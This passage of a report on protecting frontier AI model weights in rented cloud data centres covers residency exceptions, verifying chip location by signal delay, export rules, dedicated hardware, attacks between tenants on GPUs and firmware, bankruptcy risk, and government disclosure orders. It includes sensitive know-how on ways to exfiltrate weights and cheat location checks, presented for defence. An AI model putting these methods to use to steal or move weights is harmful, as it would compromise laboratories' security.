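| Resource names and technical settings | Same promise as for content | Outside the definition of customer data |
| Logs and telemetry from the provider's systems | No promise in the clause | A promise for personal data, which Microsoft replaces with pseudonyms |
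| Support data | No separate promise, but EU-based staff provide support | Microsoft stores it in the boundary but may process it elsewhere |
| Viewing from abroad | Forbidden | Permitted for operating and supporting the services |

Resource names can be revealing, because engineers often name a storage folder after the model and the date. Support data can matter more. When a training job crashes, an engineer may send the provider a *memory dump*, a copy of whatever was in the machine's memory at that moment, which could contain pieces of the weights. Azure customers have to change a setting before Microsoft stores their support data inside the boundary.

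Microsoft says data is viewed from abroad because the expert teams that staff its cloud are spread around the world. Engineers elsewhere use virtual desktops that run inside the boundary, which let them view "data snippets" without a physical transfer (Microsoft, 2024). This is a real obstacle to stealing weights, because a screen of text shows perhaps five kilobytes, and reading out a two-terabyte model at one screen a second would take more than twelve years. A spy who could run a program on the desktop might encode the weights as patterns of pixels and record them much faster. Some secrets are also short enough to read off the screen, such as a 32-byte data key, which fits on one line.

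Microsoft publishes a log of changes to the list of permitted transfers. Since 2023 it has closed many old gaps, including a mail platform that existed only in the United States, but it has also opened new ones for AI services. In July 2024 it added a "global" option for running AI models that may process customers' data outside the boundary, and in January 2026 it added Anthropic's models to the transfers that apply to all the covered services.

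Most of these exceptions apply to ready-made services, so a laboratory that rents plain virtual machines in a European region avoids them, but its account data may still leave Europe. In mid-2024 Microsoft said that Azure Databricks, a data-processing service, kept users' names and email addresses in the United States. An attacker could use a list of a project's engineers to trick one of them into giving up a password.

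### Proving where a chip is

The easiest evidence to get is the region name in the console, the server inventory and the auditor's report on the site. All of it comes from the provider or from an auditor the provider pays.

A site visit is better, if the contract allows one, because the visitor can count racks and compare serial numbers with the inventory. But *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, warns that dishonest buyers can pass an inspection with non-working replica servers while the real chips go elsewhere. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to "periodic" inspections because an operator who knows the date can rearrange the building beforehand.

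Replicas can't pass a test that uses each GPU's built-in identity key, which certifies its attestation reports. During a visit, the laboratory's staff can send every chip a random number, check the signed answers, and record which identities belong to which rack. If a repeat test a month later finds the same identities, the chips are the same ones. They may still have been moved between tests, and ruling that out requires a second kind of test.

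### Distance from delay

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and nobody can speed it up. If a server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends a chip a question and times the answer, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The signal has to go there and back, so the formula divides by two:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is within 100 kilometres. The true distance is usually smaller, because cables bend and the chip takes time to respond. The table shows what a customer with a landmark in Frankfurt could conclude.

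| Round trip | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Only in Germany |
| 3 ms | 300 km | Also in northern Switzerland, which is inside Microsoft's boundary but outside the EU |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Also in London, outside both |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Also in Moscow |

Someone cheating with a microwave link or hollow-core fibre could send signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. The 1-millisecond limit would then allow a distance of 150 kilometres, just far enough to reach France. Landmarks in several cities narrow down the location, since the chip has to be inside all of their circles.

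An operator can delay an answer on purpose but cannot make it arrive early, so cheating this way only enlarges the circle. An article in the Washington Examiner argues that an unexpectedly large circle is itself a reason for suspicion. But a busy network can also slow an answer, so a delay does not prove that a chip has moved.

The landmark must also verify which chip answered. A signature can prove this, but it takes time to compute, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. One solution is to give the chip and the landmark a shared secret beforehand. The chip then answers at once with a short code derived from the secret, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

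A provider cannot cheat the location check by relaying the question to a chip in another country, because the longer journey adds a measurable delay. The greater danger is that a provider that has promised Frankfurt runs the laboratory's job on servers abroad and forwards every location question to spare chips in Frankfurt, which answer quickly and with genuine signatures. To prevent this, the laboratory has to tie the location check to the attestation report, so that its key service releases the checkpoint's key only to the chip that has just answered from nearby. Even this fails if somebody has extracted the chip's secrets and put them in an ordinary computer near the landmark.

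These methods locate only chips. A file has no identity key and cannot respond to a landmark's queries, so no landmark can detect a copy of the weights on a drive in another country.

### Location checks for exported chips

Most work on these checks comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. She interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

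The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurement passed. GPS failed, and its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurement. CSET nevertheless warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, and recommends using inspections to follow up leads from the checks. It also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A laboratory could do the same on a small scale by renting space for its own landmark in another company's building nearby.

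Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, optional software for monitoring GPUs that was announced in December 2025, includes a version of delay measurement. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software times messages to Nvidia's servers and locates a chip about as precisely as other internet services do. That is probably precise enough to identify the country but not the building. The machines' operator installs the software, so a tenant without control of the operating system would see the results only if the provider shared them.

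The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. On-site audits and delay measurement would both qualify. The bill does not require chips to stop working when they leave the permitted area, so a faulty location reading would not halt a training run. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a passage that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

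The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted on it.

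Under the March text, the duty applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. A provider with a cluster in Norway would have to be able to show that its chips had not gone to a forbidden destination, but one with a cluster in Texas would not. Neither provider would have to give its tenants the results.

### Who the tenant is

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, put a rule into force on 19 November 2026 that concerns who rents computing power more than where the hardware is. For years BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore go to a third country and lawfully rent chips it was not allowed to import.

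Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-GPU servers, reach the threshold. Linked data centres that share work count as one. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

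"Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider can't protect itself by not asking. In practice it has to find out who ultimately owns each large tenant, how much computing power that tenant gets across linked sites, and whether either has changed since the chips arrived. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips located in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.

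A laboratory's provider now has a legal reason to know who else rents in the building, and the laboratory can ask for that information in its contract, though the rule gives tenants no right to it. The rule also does not control where AI model weights go. It formally removed an export classification for them that the government had created in January 2025 and never enforced.

### What location is worth to a laboratory

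The location of a large cluster's hardware is easy to prove, because nobody can move a campus the size of the one in Abilene unnoticed. Individual servers and drives can be removed, so a contract should say that no drive leaves the building until the laboratory has seen it destroyed.

The weights can leave without any hardware. For the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model, the copying time is:

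2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second = 1,600 seconds

At 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes about 27 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, it takes four and a half hours, and the 14-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example takes 31 hours. The destination hardly affects these times, because a longer cable delays the start of the transfer by only milliseconds. A residency clause would not slow the copy, and the landmark checks would not detect it, because the chips would still be in the right place.

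A data center's location determines which state's police can search it and arrest its technicians, and which courts can order the provider to preserve evidence there. It also determines which government can most easily get its people inside, with or without a warrant. This matters most where confidential computing leaves only physical attacks. A laboratory that fears a particular government should therefore keep its cluster out of that government's territory, however good the encryption is. The government of the provider's home country can still give orders to the parent company, wherever the machines are.

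## Hardware reserved for one customer

A cluster in the agreed country may still share its building, network and management systems with other customers. A laboratory that rents *dedicated* hardware therefore needs to know which layers its contract reserves for it.

| Layer | What sharing exposes | Where current products reserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | GPU memory, if several customers take turns on one chip | Wherever the customer rents whole GPUs |
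| Host | Everything on the server, if a neighbour breaks out of its virtual machine or container | Dedicated hosts, bare metal and most larger products |
| Rack | The timing and volume of traffic between GPUs | Only where the customer rents every GPU on the same NVLink network |
| Network fabric | Server memory, if access keys leak, and network capacity | Separate installations; a public region normally divides one fabric by software |
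| Storage | Checkpoints, if access rules fail | Storage inside a separate installation, but not a region's ordinary object store |
| Control plane | The power to start, stop and reinstall machines | Oracle's dedicated regions and disconnected systems |
| Building | Physical contact with the servers | The customer's own site or a single-customer campus |
| Staff | The passwords and knowledge of people who also work for others | Only systems that the customer's own staff operate |

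### What a neighbour can reach

A malicious customer on shared hardware gains the most from flaws in the software that separates tenants. In July 2025 the security company Wiz reported such a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers (packaged programs) use GPUs. A malicious container needed three lines of configuration to take full control of its host. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments and could expose the models of every customer on the same hardware, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025). Nvidia has fixed it. On a host reserved for one laboratory, an attacker would first have had to get a container into that laboratory's own cluster.

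A customer sharing the hardware can also attack its memory chips. Repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation GPUs with error correction off. On one of the four, they took over the host even with error correction on, but they rented the other three from a cloud provider that offered no way to turn it on. The attack flipped no bits on the GPUs they tested that have high-bandwidth memory, which frontier training uses, so for now it is mainly a reason not to share cheaper GPUs.

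Reserving whole GPUs does not hide the traffic between them. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) rented two virtual machines on Google Cloud whose separate V100 GPUs were still joined by an unused NVLink connection. They installed an older driver on the spying machine, read its traffic counters, and worked out which cartoon character the other machine was drawing, with an accuracy score (F1) above 88%. The counters record how much data moves and when, not its content, so a spy could use them to learn about a model's design or training schedule but not to copy its weights. The V100 dates from 2017, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the switches that join GPUs in newer servers. A laboratory can avoid this possible leak by renting whole NVLink networks, which on current racks means all 72 GPUs.

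The network between servers is more dangerous to share, because any machine with the right address and access key can use it to read another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked key or a careless configuration could let one tenant read or corrupt another's data at high speed, undetected.

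Customers who share hardware also compete for its capacity, and *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes attacks that deliberately exhaust a shared network card. Congestion at one server can delay a whole training run, because thousands of GPUs may have to wait for the slowest server before starting the next step.

### The products compared

A *dedicated host* is a server that runs only one customer's virtual machines. The provider still runs the hypervisor on it, whereas a bare-metal server has no hypervisor. Larger products reserve a room, a site or an entire cloud region for one customer.

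| Product | Reserved for | Control plane | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated host | One customer | Shared with the region | Provider |
| Bare-metal server | One customer, until it goes back | Shared with the region | Provider for the hardware, customer for the software |
| AWS Dedicated Local Zone | One customer or a community | Management tools in the parent region | AWS |
| AWS AI Factory | One customer or its "trusted community" | Console and interfaces of the parent region | AWS |
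| Oracle Dedicated Region | One organisation, with one or several tenants | Local | Oracle |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | The customer and any users it admits | Local, with no link to Google | Google or a partner |
| Azure Local, disconnected | The customer | Local, in a virtual machine | Customer or its contractor |
| Campus for one laboratory | One laboratory | Usually the cloud provider's | Data centre operator and cloud provider |

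"Exclusive" hardware can serve more than one organisation. AWS lets several organisations share an AI Factory as a trusted community. Oracle's *Dedicated Region Overview* says the customer chooses between single and multiple tenancy when it signs, and Oracle does not treat this as a choice to change later. A laboratory's contract should name the legal entities that may use the hardware, including the provider's own research teams if they are allowed in.

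AWS's two products share the most with the public cloud. An AI Factory appears in the customer's account beside the ordinary data centres of its parent region, and AWS says training data stays inside the installation unless the customer connects it to regional services such as Amazon S3. The customer gets its own chips and fast storage, but an intruder who controlled the region's identity system might be able to send commands to the reserved machines. Oracle instead keeps its dedicated regions in separate *realms*, the term its *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ* uses for administrative divisions that have no connection to the public cloud's.

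The disconnected systems go further. Google's air-gapped cloud starts at four racks. In Luxembourg, according to Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google supplies the platform, LuxConnect provides the building, and Telindus installs and updates the system. Google's staff then have no routine access, but the customer has to trust two more companies.

Microsoft's version leaves ownership and day-to-day control with the customer, but its maximum size has been disputed. In early 2026 Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t* argued that the disconnected system was limited to about one rack, and that the larger version needed a permanent link to Microsoft. In April Microsoft (2026) raised the limit for Azure Local to thousands of servers, but did not explicitly say that an installation of that size could run disconnected. It recommended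 the larger systems for inference and analytics, not for training. Customers must also justify their need for disconnected operation to Microsoft (Gaynor, 2026, *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*).

Provider-operated products come closer to the size of a frontier cluster. Oracle advertises dedicated regions of more than 450 racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, 450 racks would hold 32,400 GPUs, about a third of the number in the earlier example of a 100,000-accelerator run. AWS, Nvidia and the Saudi company HUMAIN plan to install up to 150,000 chips in a data centre that HUMAIN operates, according to Verdict's *AWS introduces AI Factories for on-premises AI infrastructure*.

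### What exclusivity leaves in place

Only AWS personnel may operate an AI Factory, even in the customer's building. AWS can apply nationality or clearance requirements to the local staff, but these requirements do not reserve the staff for one customer.

Oracle lets customers put their own firewall between a dedicated region and the internet, but they may not alter or block Oracle's management traffic, according to its *Dedicated Region Security*. They must also apply changes to Oracle's list of permitted connections within 72 hours. Oracle limits its engineers to approved devices and time-limited sessions, and logs their work. These are sensible controls on individual engineers, but Oracle decides who gets a session.

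Updates bring outside code onto reserved machines. Oracle says dedicated regions receive "thousands of updates", and it gives 15 days' notice of known disruptive changes. A firmware update could weaken security without disrupting anything, and such an update might arrive without notice. A laboratory should ask for notice of every firmware change, with a digital fingerprint of the new version.

Azure Local customers choose when to install updates. On Google's air-gapped system, staff carry the software in on a portable drive and compare its checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, with the expected value. Google allows SHA-256 or MD5 checksums. SHA-256 is the better choice because researchers have been able to make different files with the same MD5 checksum since 2004. Either check can catch a file that someone damaged or swapped on the way, but not malicious code that Google itself released.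 Few customers could find such code by inspecting the software.

The customer also still relies on a landlord and maintenance crews. AWS lets the customer use space leased from a colocation company, which rents rooms in one building to many firms. The laboratory may then have exclusive use of the servers but share the loading dock, cooling plant and guards with other tenants. Oracle fences off a secure area for its equipment inside the customer's data centre, where it repairs machines, runs audits and manages the destruction of data. The customer controls entry to the data centre, so it can at least record who comes and goes.

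### The life of a reserved machine

A promise to reserve a server for one customer covers only the time that customer has it. The contract needs separate clauses for the other stages of the server's life, including its use by earlier and later customers.

| Stage | Clause | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Sealed shipment from the maker to the site, and a right to inspect | The maker's serial-number list, matched to the GPUs' identity keys |
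| Firmware check | Approved firmware reinstalled before first use and after every repair | Attestation reports, checked against values from the chip maker |
| Replacement of parts | New parts only, and no used drive leaves the site intact | An updated inventory and a repair log |
| Idle capacity | No other user without written consent | The assignment history of each serial number |
| Wiping and disposal | A named erasure standard, with a witness for destruction | Erasure logs and a destruction certificate for each drive |

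The firmware clause matters because a rented "dedicated" server is often second-hand. In 2019, researchers at the security company Eclypsium pointed out that a bare-metal server might have had dozens of earlier users, each with direct control of the hardware. They tested the risk on IBM's SoftLayer cloud by renting a server, making a small change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller, and returning the server (The Register, 2019). When they rented the same machine from another account, the change was still there, because IBM had not cleaned the firmware between customers. IBM responded by reinstalling this firmware before passing a server on.

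A hostile customer could have left something more harmful than a small change. *LightsOut* (2026), a history of research on these controllers, lists a 2019 project that read a server's main memory through the controller and a 2021 discovery of malicious code inside a controller.

Oracle says it uses custom hardware to wipe and reinstall firmware for every new tenancy. That is the right remedy, but the tenant has to trust Oracle that it worked on a given machine. Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019) built a bare-metal cloud that gives tenants better evidence. A new server starts in a quarantined part of the network and reports fingerprints of its firmware to a checking service, which the tenant can run itself. The server joins the tenant's other machines only if it passes the check. A laboratory could demand the same procedure for a large cluster, but the firmware makers would have to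 supply reference values to compare the fingerprints against.

Repairs keep changing the inventory. Of the roughly 460 interruptions to the Llama 3 run, Meta counted 419 as unexpected failures, over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. The rest were planned maintenance. At that rate of unexpected failures, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 a day:

419 failures ÷ 54 days × 100,000 GPUs ÷ 16,384 GPUs ≈ 47 failures a day

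If one in ten required a new part, technicians would replace about five parts every day. An annual audit would miss nearly all of these changes, so the tenant needs a live inventory. Failed GPUs may go back to the manufacturer under warranty. They pose a much smaller risk than returned drives because their main memory loses its contents without power. The replacements deserve more attention because they arrive with firmware the laboratory has not checked.

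At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a provider with 10,000 idle GPUs loses $480,000 a day in rent, which gives it a strong reason to rent them to someone else between a customer's runs. Ordinary cloud rules may allow this. Oracle takes back a bare-metal server if the customer stops it for more than 48 hours, according to its *Hardware Reclamation for Stopped Bare Metal Instances*. When the customer restarts, it gets a different machine, with a different serial number and possibly different firmware. To keep the same machines, a laboratory has to negotiate an exception or leave them running.

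Contracts often refer to SP 800-88, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, for the disposal of drives. It describes three methods: *clearing*, which prevents recovery with ordinary software; *purging*, which also prevents recovery with laboratory methods; and physical destruction. Destroying the encryption key can count as purging if the drive never held unencrypted data and no copy of the key survives. A destruction certificate is only a statement by the company that did the work. It is more useful when the tenant compares it with the delivery list and the current inventory, because a delivered drive that appears on neither the inventory nor a certificate is missing.

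### When a company in the chain fails

A laboratory may rent from a cloud company that leases its building from a developer, and lenders may hold claims on the chips, the building or both. CoreWeave, for example, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 against Nvidia chips. The cloud company's promise of exclusive use doesn't automatically bind the developer or the lenders, who never signed it.

If the cloud company goes bankrupt in the United States, section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets it reject its contract with the laboratory if the court approves. The laboratory then has a claim for damages, normally as an unsecured creditor. The code also overrides most clauses that end a contract because of bankruptcy, so the laboratory may be unable to leave while the company decides whether to keep the contract. The company can usually transfer the contract to a buyer that shows it will perform, even if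 the contract forbids transfers.

A tenant of a building has more protection. If a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease, section 365(h) lets the tenant stay for the rest of the term and deduct from the rent the cost of services that the landlord stops providing. Only the leaseholder has this right, so a laboratory that leases a campus directly would have it, but one that buys computing from a cloud company on the same campus would not. Some courts have allowed a bankruptcy sale to end the right when the tenant failed to object.

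A customer that owns its machines can still depend on the host for power. Core Scientific, a data centre company that later leased space to CoreWeave, went bankrupt in December 2022 while hosting about 37,000 Bitcoin-mining machines that belonged to the lender Celsius. The two companies disagreed over electricity charges, and within weeks Core Scientific got permission to switch the machines off. Celsius still owned them but earned nothing from them until it found another site.

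Under the commercial code that US states have adopted, a lender whose borrower defaults may seize pledged equipment or disable it in place, even if the borrower is not bankrupt. The lender may do this without going to court, provided it does not breach the peace. If a customer leases goods in the ordinary course of business, the code protects it from the lessor's lenders. But a cloud contract usually sells a service, so a laboratory could not count on that protection.

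The weights remain the laboratory's property, and a lender with a claim on a drive gets no right to the files on it, but the lender could still sell the drive with the files in place. A laboratory therefore needs a *non-disturbance agreement* from each lender and landlord, which is a promise to leave the cluster alone as long as the laboratory pays. The agreement should also forbid anyone to remove or resell storage before wiping it, and let the laboratory pay the rent or the electricity bill directly if the cloud company stops paying.

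If a buyer acquires the cloud company's shares, the laboratory's contract stays with the same legal entity, so a clause against transferring the contract normally has no effect. The laboratory needs a *change-of-control clause* that lets it leave with its data if a competitor or an unacceptable foreign owner takes over. This right is little use if no other provider has a comparable cluster free, and the new owner's staff would run the control plane while the laboratory looked for one.

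Customer-held keys are more useful when a provider collapses than while a job is running. The laboratory can stop its work, withdraw the master key and leave the provider's creditors with unreadable checkpoints. It should keep a recent checkpoint with an unrelated company, under a separate key, so that it can resume the run elsewhere.

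## Government orders that override the contract

A government with power over the provider can order it to do what its contract forbids. Lenders and landlords can sign away their right to interfere with a cluster, but governments rarely do.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a court can order a provider to hand over files despite the provider's promises to its customers. Lawyers call this *compelled disclosure*. The court can fine a provider that refuses. Courts also do not normally enforce a promise to break the law, so a laboratory would be unlikely to win damages from a provider that obeyed a valid order.

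### "Possession, custody, or control"

In 2013 US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires providers of communication and computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

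For a sovereign cloud, the important word in the act is "control", which US courts usually take to mean a legal right to obtain the data, though some also accept a practical ability to do so. An American parent normally controls a wholly owned subsidiary. A report by the French Assemblée nationale accordingly describes the act as covering American companies and all the companies they control.

AWS correctly points out that the act also applies to foreign providers with operations in the United States. But the US subsidiary of a European company has to hand over only the data it controls, which would not normally include data on its parent's servers in Europe.

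The law was written with emails in mind, but it also covers data "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent to the provider. That appears to include weights trained on uploaded data. The law concerns services offered to the public, so a cluster built for one laboratory might fall outside it, but prosecutors could then use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant.

US investigators normally need a warrant to get the content of files, and a judge must first find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. If the warrant conflicts with another country's law, the provider can ask the judge to weigh that conflict. The CLOUD Act itself gives the provider a right to challenge the warrant only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and the other country has an agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia were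 the first to sign one.

The US government has less need to go through the provider when the laboratory is American, because it can serve the order on the laboratory directly. Orders to the provider matter more to foreign laboratories, and to any laboratory from which the authorities want to keep the order secret.

### Section 702 and secrecy

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States to collect foreign intelligence. A special court approves the programme's rules each year but not the individual targets. Americans and American companies cannot be targets, but a foreign laboratory could be one if the government expected its data to contain foreign intelligence.

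In 2024 Congress extended the duty to cooperate under section 702 to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The government might therefore be able to serve an order on the company that runs a data centre without telling the cloud provider that rents it. Congress has to renew section 702 periodically and was debating renewal again in May 2026.

Executive Order 12333 governs US intelligence agencies' own spying and gives them no power over companies. A December 2025 French Senate report mistakenly lists it alongside FISA and the CLOUD Act as a means of compelling providers.

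Orders under section 702 are secret. In criminal cases, a judge can forbid the provider to tell its customer about an order if a warning might lead to the destruction of evidence or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The laboratory cannot object to an order it doesn't know about, so it depends on the provider's lawyers to object.

### AWS's clause on orders

The addendum to AWS's European contract sets out what AWS will do when any government, European or foreign, orders it to disclose a customer's content.

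| Step | AWS's commitment | Value for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | "Every reasonable effort" to send the authority to the customer | Lets the laboratory use its own lawyers, but an authority that wants secrecy will decline |
| Notify | Prompt notice if the law allows it, and otherwise an effort to have the ban lifted | None while a secrecy order lasts |
| Challenge | "All legally valid efforts" against orders that conflict with EU law or are overbroad | Considerable, though AWS chooses the arguments |
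| Disclose the minimum | Only as much content as the order requires | Small, because an order for a model covers all its weights |

These commitments only require AWS to make an effort, so it can keep every one of them and still hand over the weights. They are still worth having, because a provider with a duty to contest orders is less likely to cooperate informally, and an authority that expects a long court case may look for the data elsewhere.

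All four steps apply to content. For customer-created metadata, the addendum mentions only the duty to challenge, and only as a condition of moving the metadata out of the EU.

The duty to challenge an order is strongest where the order conflicts with EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a clear conflict for personal data because it restricts transfers to foreign authorities. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to guard against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU, which includes most weights, where that access would conflict with EU or national law. A laboratory could argue that European law protects its weights as a trade secret, though this argument is less familiar than one based on the GDPR.

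In response to concerns about the CLOUD Act, AWS says it has disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting the figure in 2020. In May 2026, Arnaud David, an AWS public policy director, told French deputies under oath that AWS had disclosed no data belonging to companies or governments located outside the United States (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). His statement would cover a French laboratory that trained its model in Virginia, but the published one would not, because the data was stored in the United States. Neither would cover Anthropic's cluster in Indiana.

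David said the count included requests that came with a demand for secrecy. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, said he did not see how a company could give an exact count when some requests were secret. Google's representative told the same hearing that US law allowed his company to publish only a range, from 0 to 500. AWS's figure may well be right, but outsiders can't check it.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

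On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee on public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, about public-sector data. Heise's *Not sovereign* explains that the data had reached Microsoft through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies. The committee asked him to guarantee under oath that the data would never go to the US government without the explicit agreement of the French authorities. He answered that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened.

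Carniaux was asked a narrower question than was suggested by the many headlines that treated his answer as a confession that French data was open to Washington. The question assumed a legally justified injunction, as Kunert reported in The Register, and no company subject to US law could have truthfully answered yes. Carniaux also said that Microsoft resists requests that are not well-founded and asks the US authorities for permission to inform the customer. According to PPC Land, he added that Microsoft's transparency reports showed no European company affected in recent years.

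At the May 2026 hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, repeatedly asked Microsoft, AWS and Google whether they had to hand over data once every appeal had failed. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said there had been no case involving public administrations but one involving a private company in the past three years. David called the question hypothetical. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said Google cooperates when a judge in Germany, Canada, France or the United States asks it to.

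One case in three years is a low rate for a company with as many customers as Microsoft. But that rate is a poor guide to the risk for a frontier laboratory, because a government might want the laboratory's files far more than an ordinary firm's email.

### What a provider can reach

AWS and Microsoft both argue that a provider can hand over only data it can access. De Bilbao said Microsoft cannot supply usable data when the customer holds the keys in its own vault, when confidential computing protects the data, or when the data is in a separate French-run cloud.

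The argument is correct but incomplete. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to build systems they can decrypt. External keys can mean that a provider has only encrypted checkpoints to hand over, and servers without staff logins prevent it from accessing a running job. Geraud de Lescazes said Google responds to judges even when the material is unusable.

The protection has to cover every copy of the weights, though. A memory dump in a support ticket or one unencrypted checkpoint would be enough for the government to get the model. The government may also be able to read weights in use if the GPUs run without confidential mode.

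A government can also order the provider to create access that it doesn't already have. In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. A judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case the same month. Neither dispute reached a higher court, so the two cases left open whether a US judge can make a company write code to defeat its own security.

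Section 702 requires providers to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the surveillance. How far that duty extends to new software is hard to know, since the court's work is mostly secret. Australian and British law is more explicit. Australia's 2018 law lets the government order a company to build a new capability, provided the capability does not create a systemic weakness. Britain can order companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied themselves. In February 2025, after reports of such an order, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users.

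An order of this kind would defeat the argument about reach, because AWS could comply with it. AWS controls the software that keeps its engineers out of a server's memory, so it could write a version that lets them in.

Julien Lépine of AWS told the deputies that engineers in the EU have all the source code for the European cloud and can deploy and maintain it themselves. A German engineer who discovered a hidden function could therefore refuse to install it. But Lépine said AWS makes many updates every day, which would make such a function hard to find.

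A laboratory has a better defence if its own key service checks attestation reports and denies keys to any software the laboratory has not approved. This protects against an order sent only to the cloud provider. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which sign the firmware and vouch for the chips, are also American companies, and the US government could send them orders too.

### European subsidiaries and local directors

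AWS has responded to the risk of such orders by setting up four German companies, a parent and three subsidiaries, which own the infrastructure and employ the staff of its European cloud. AWS's governance page describes the parent as "locally controlled". The parent has two managing directors and a five-member advisory board, which is legally required to act in the interest of the European cloud.

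Amazon still owns these companies, and its employees hold most of the positions. Only two of the five board members are unaffiliated with Amazon. One managing director also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe, while the other leads its sovereignty work worldwide. German law normally lets the owners of this type of company give its managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them. The directors may refuse an instruction to break the law, but an American court would probably still find that Amazon has control.

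The arrangement does make such an order harder to carry out. Nobody in Seattle can log in and copy the files, so the parent would have to instruct people in Germany, who would face German courts if they broke European law. Their employment terms oblige them to follow EU law, and AWS trains them in the protections for staff who report suspected violations. AWS must also give customers 12 months' notice of a material change to the company's articles of association, unless the advisory board unanimously agrees that the change does no harm, or unless the change is necessary to comply with applicable law, which the addendum does not limit to European law.

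### Clouds run by a European partner

A partner-operated cloud takes the machines out of the American company's control. Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's technology in France. Microsoft owns no part of it, and Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. S3NS, which Thales controls, does the same with Google's technology. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has an observer's seat without a vote or a veto. In Germany, the SAP subsidiary Delos Cloud offers the public sector a service based on Microsoft's technology.

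France's SecNumCloud, a security qualification awarded by the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has the clearest ownership limits of the national requirements these clouds are built to meet. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and non-EU companies together may hold no more than 39%. They also may not have a veto or appoint most of the directors. Geraud de Lescazes acknowledged that Google's own cloud can't qualify because Google is American. S3NS obtained the qualification in December 2025, while Bleu was still waiting for it in May 2026.

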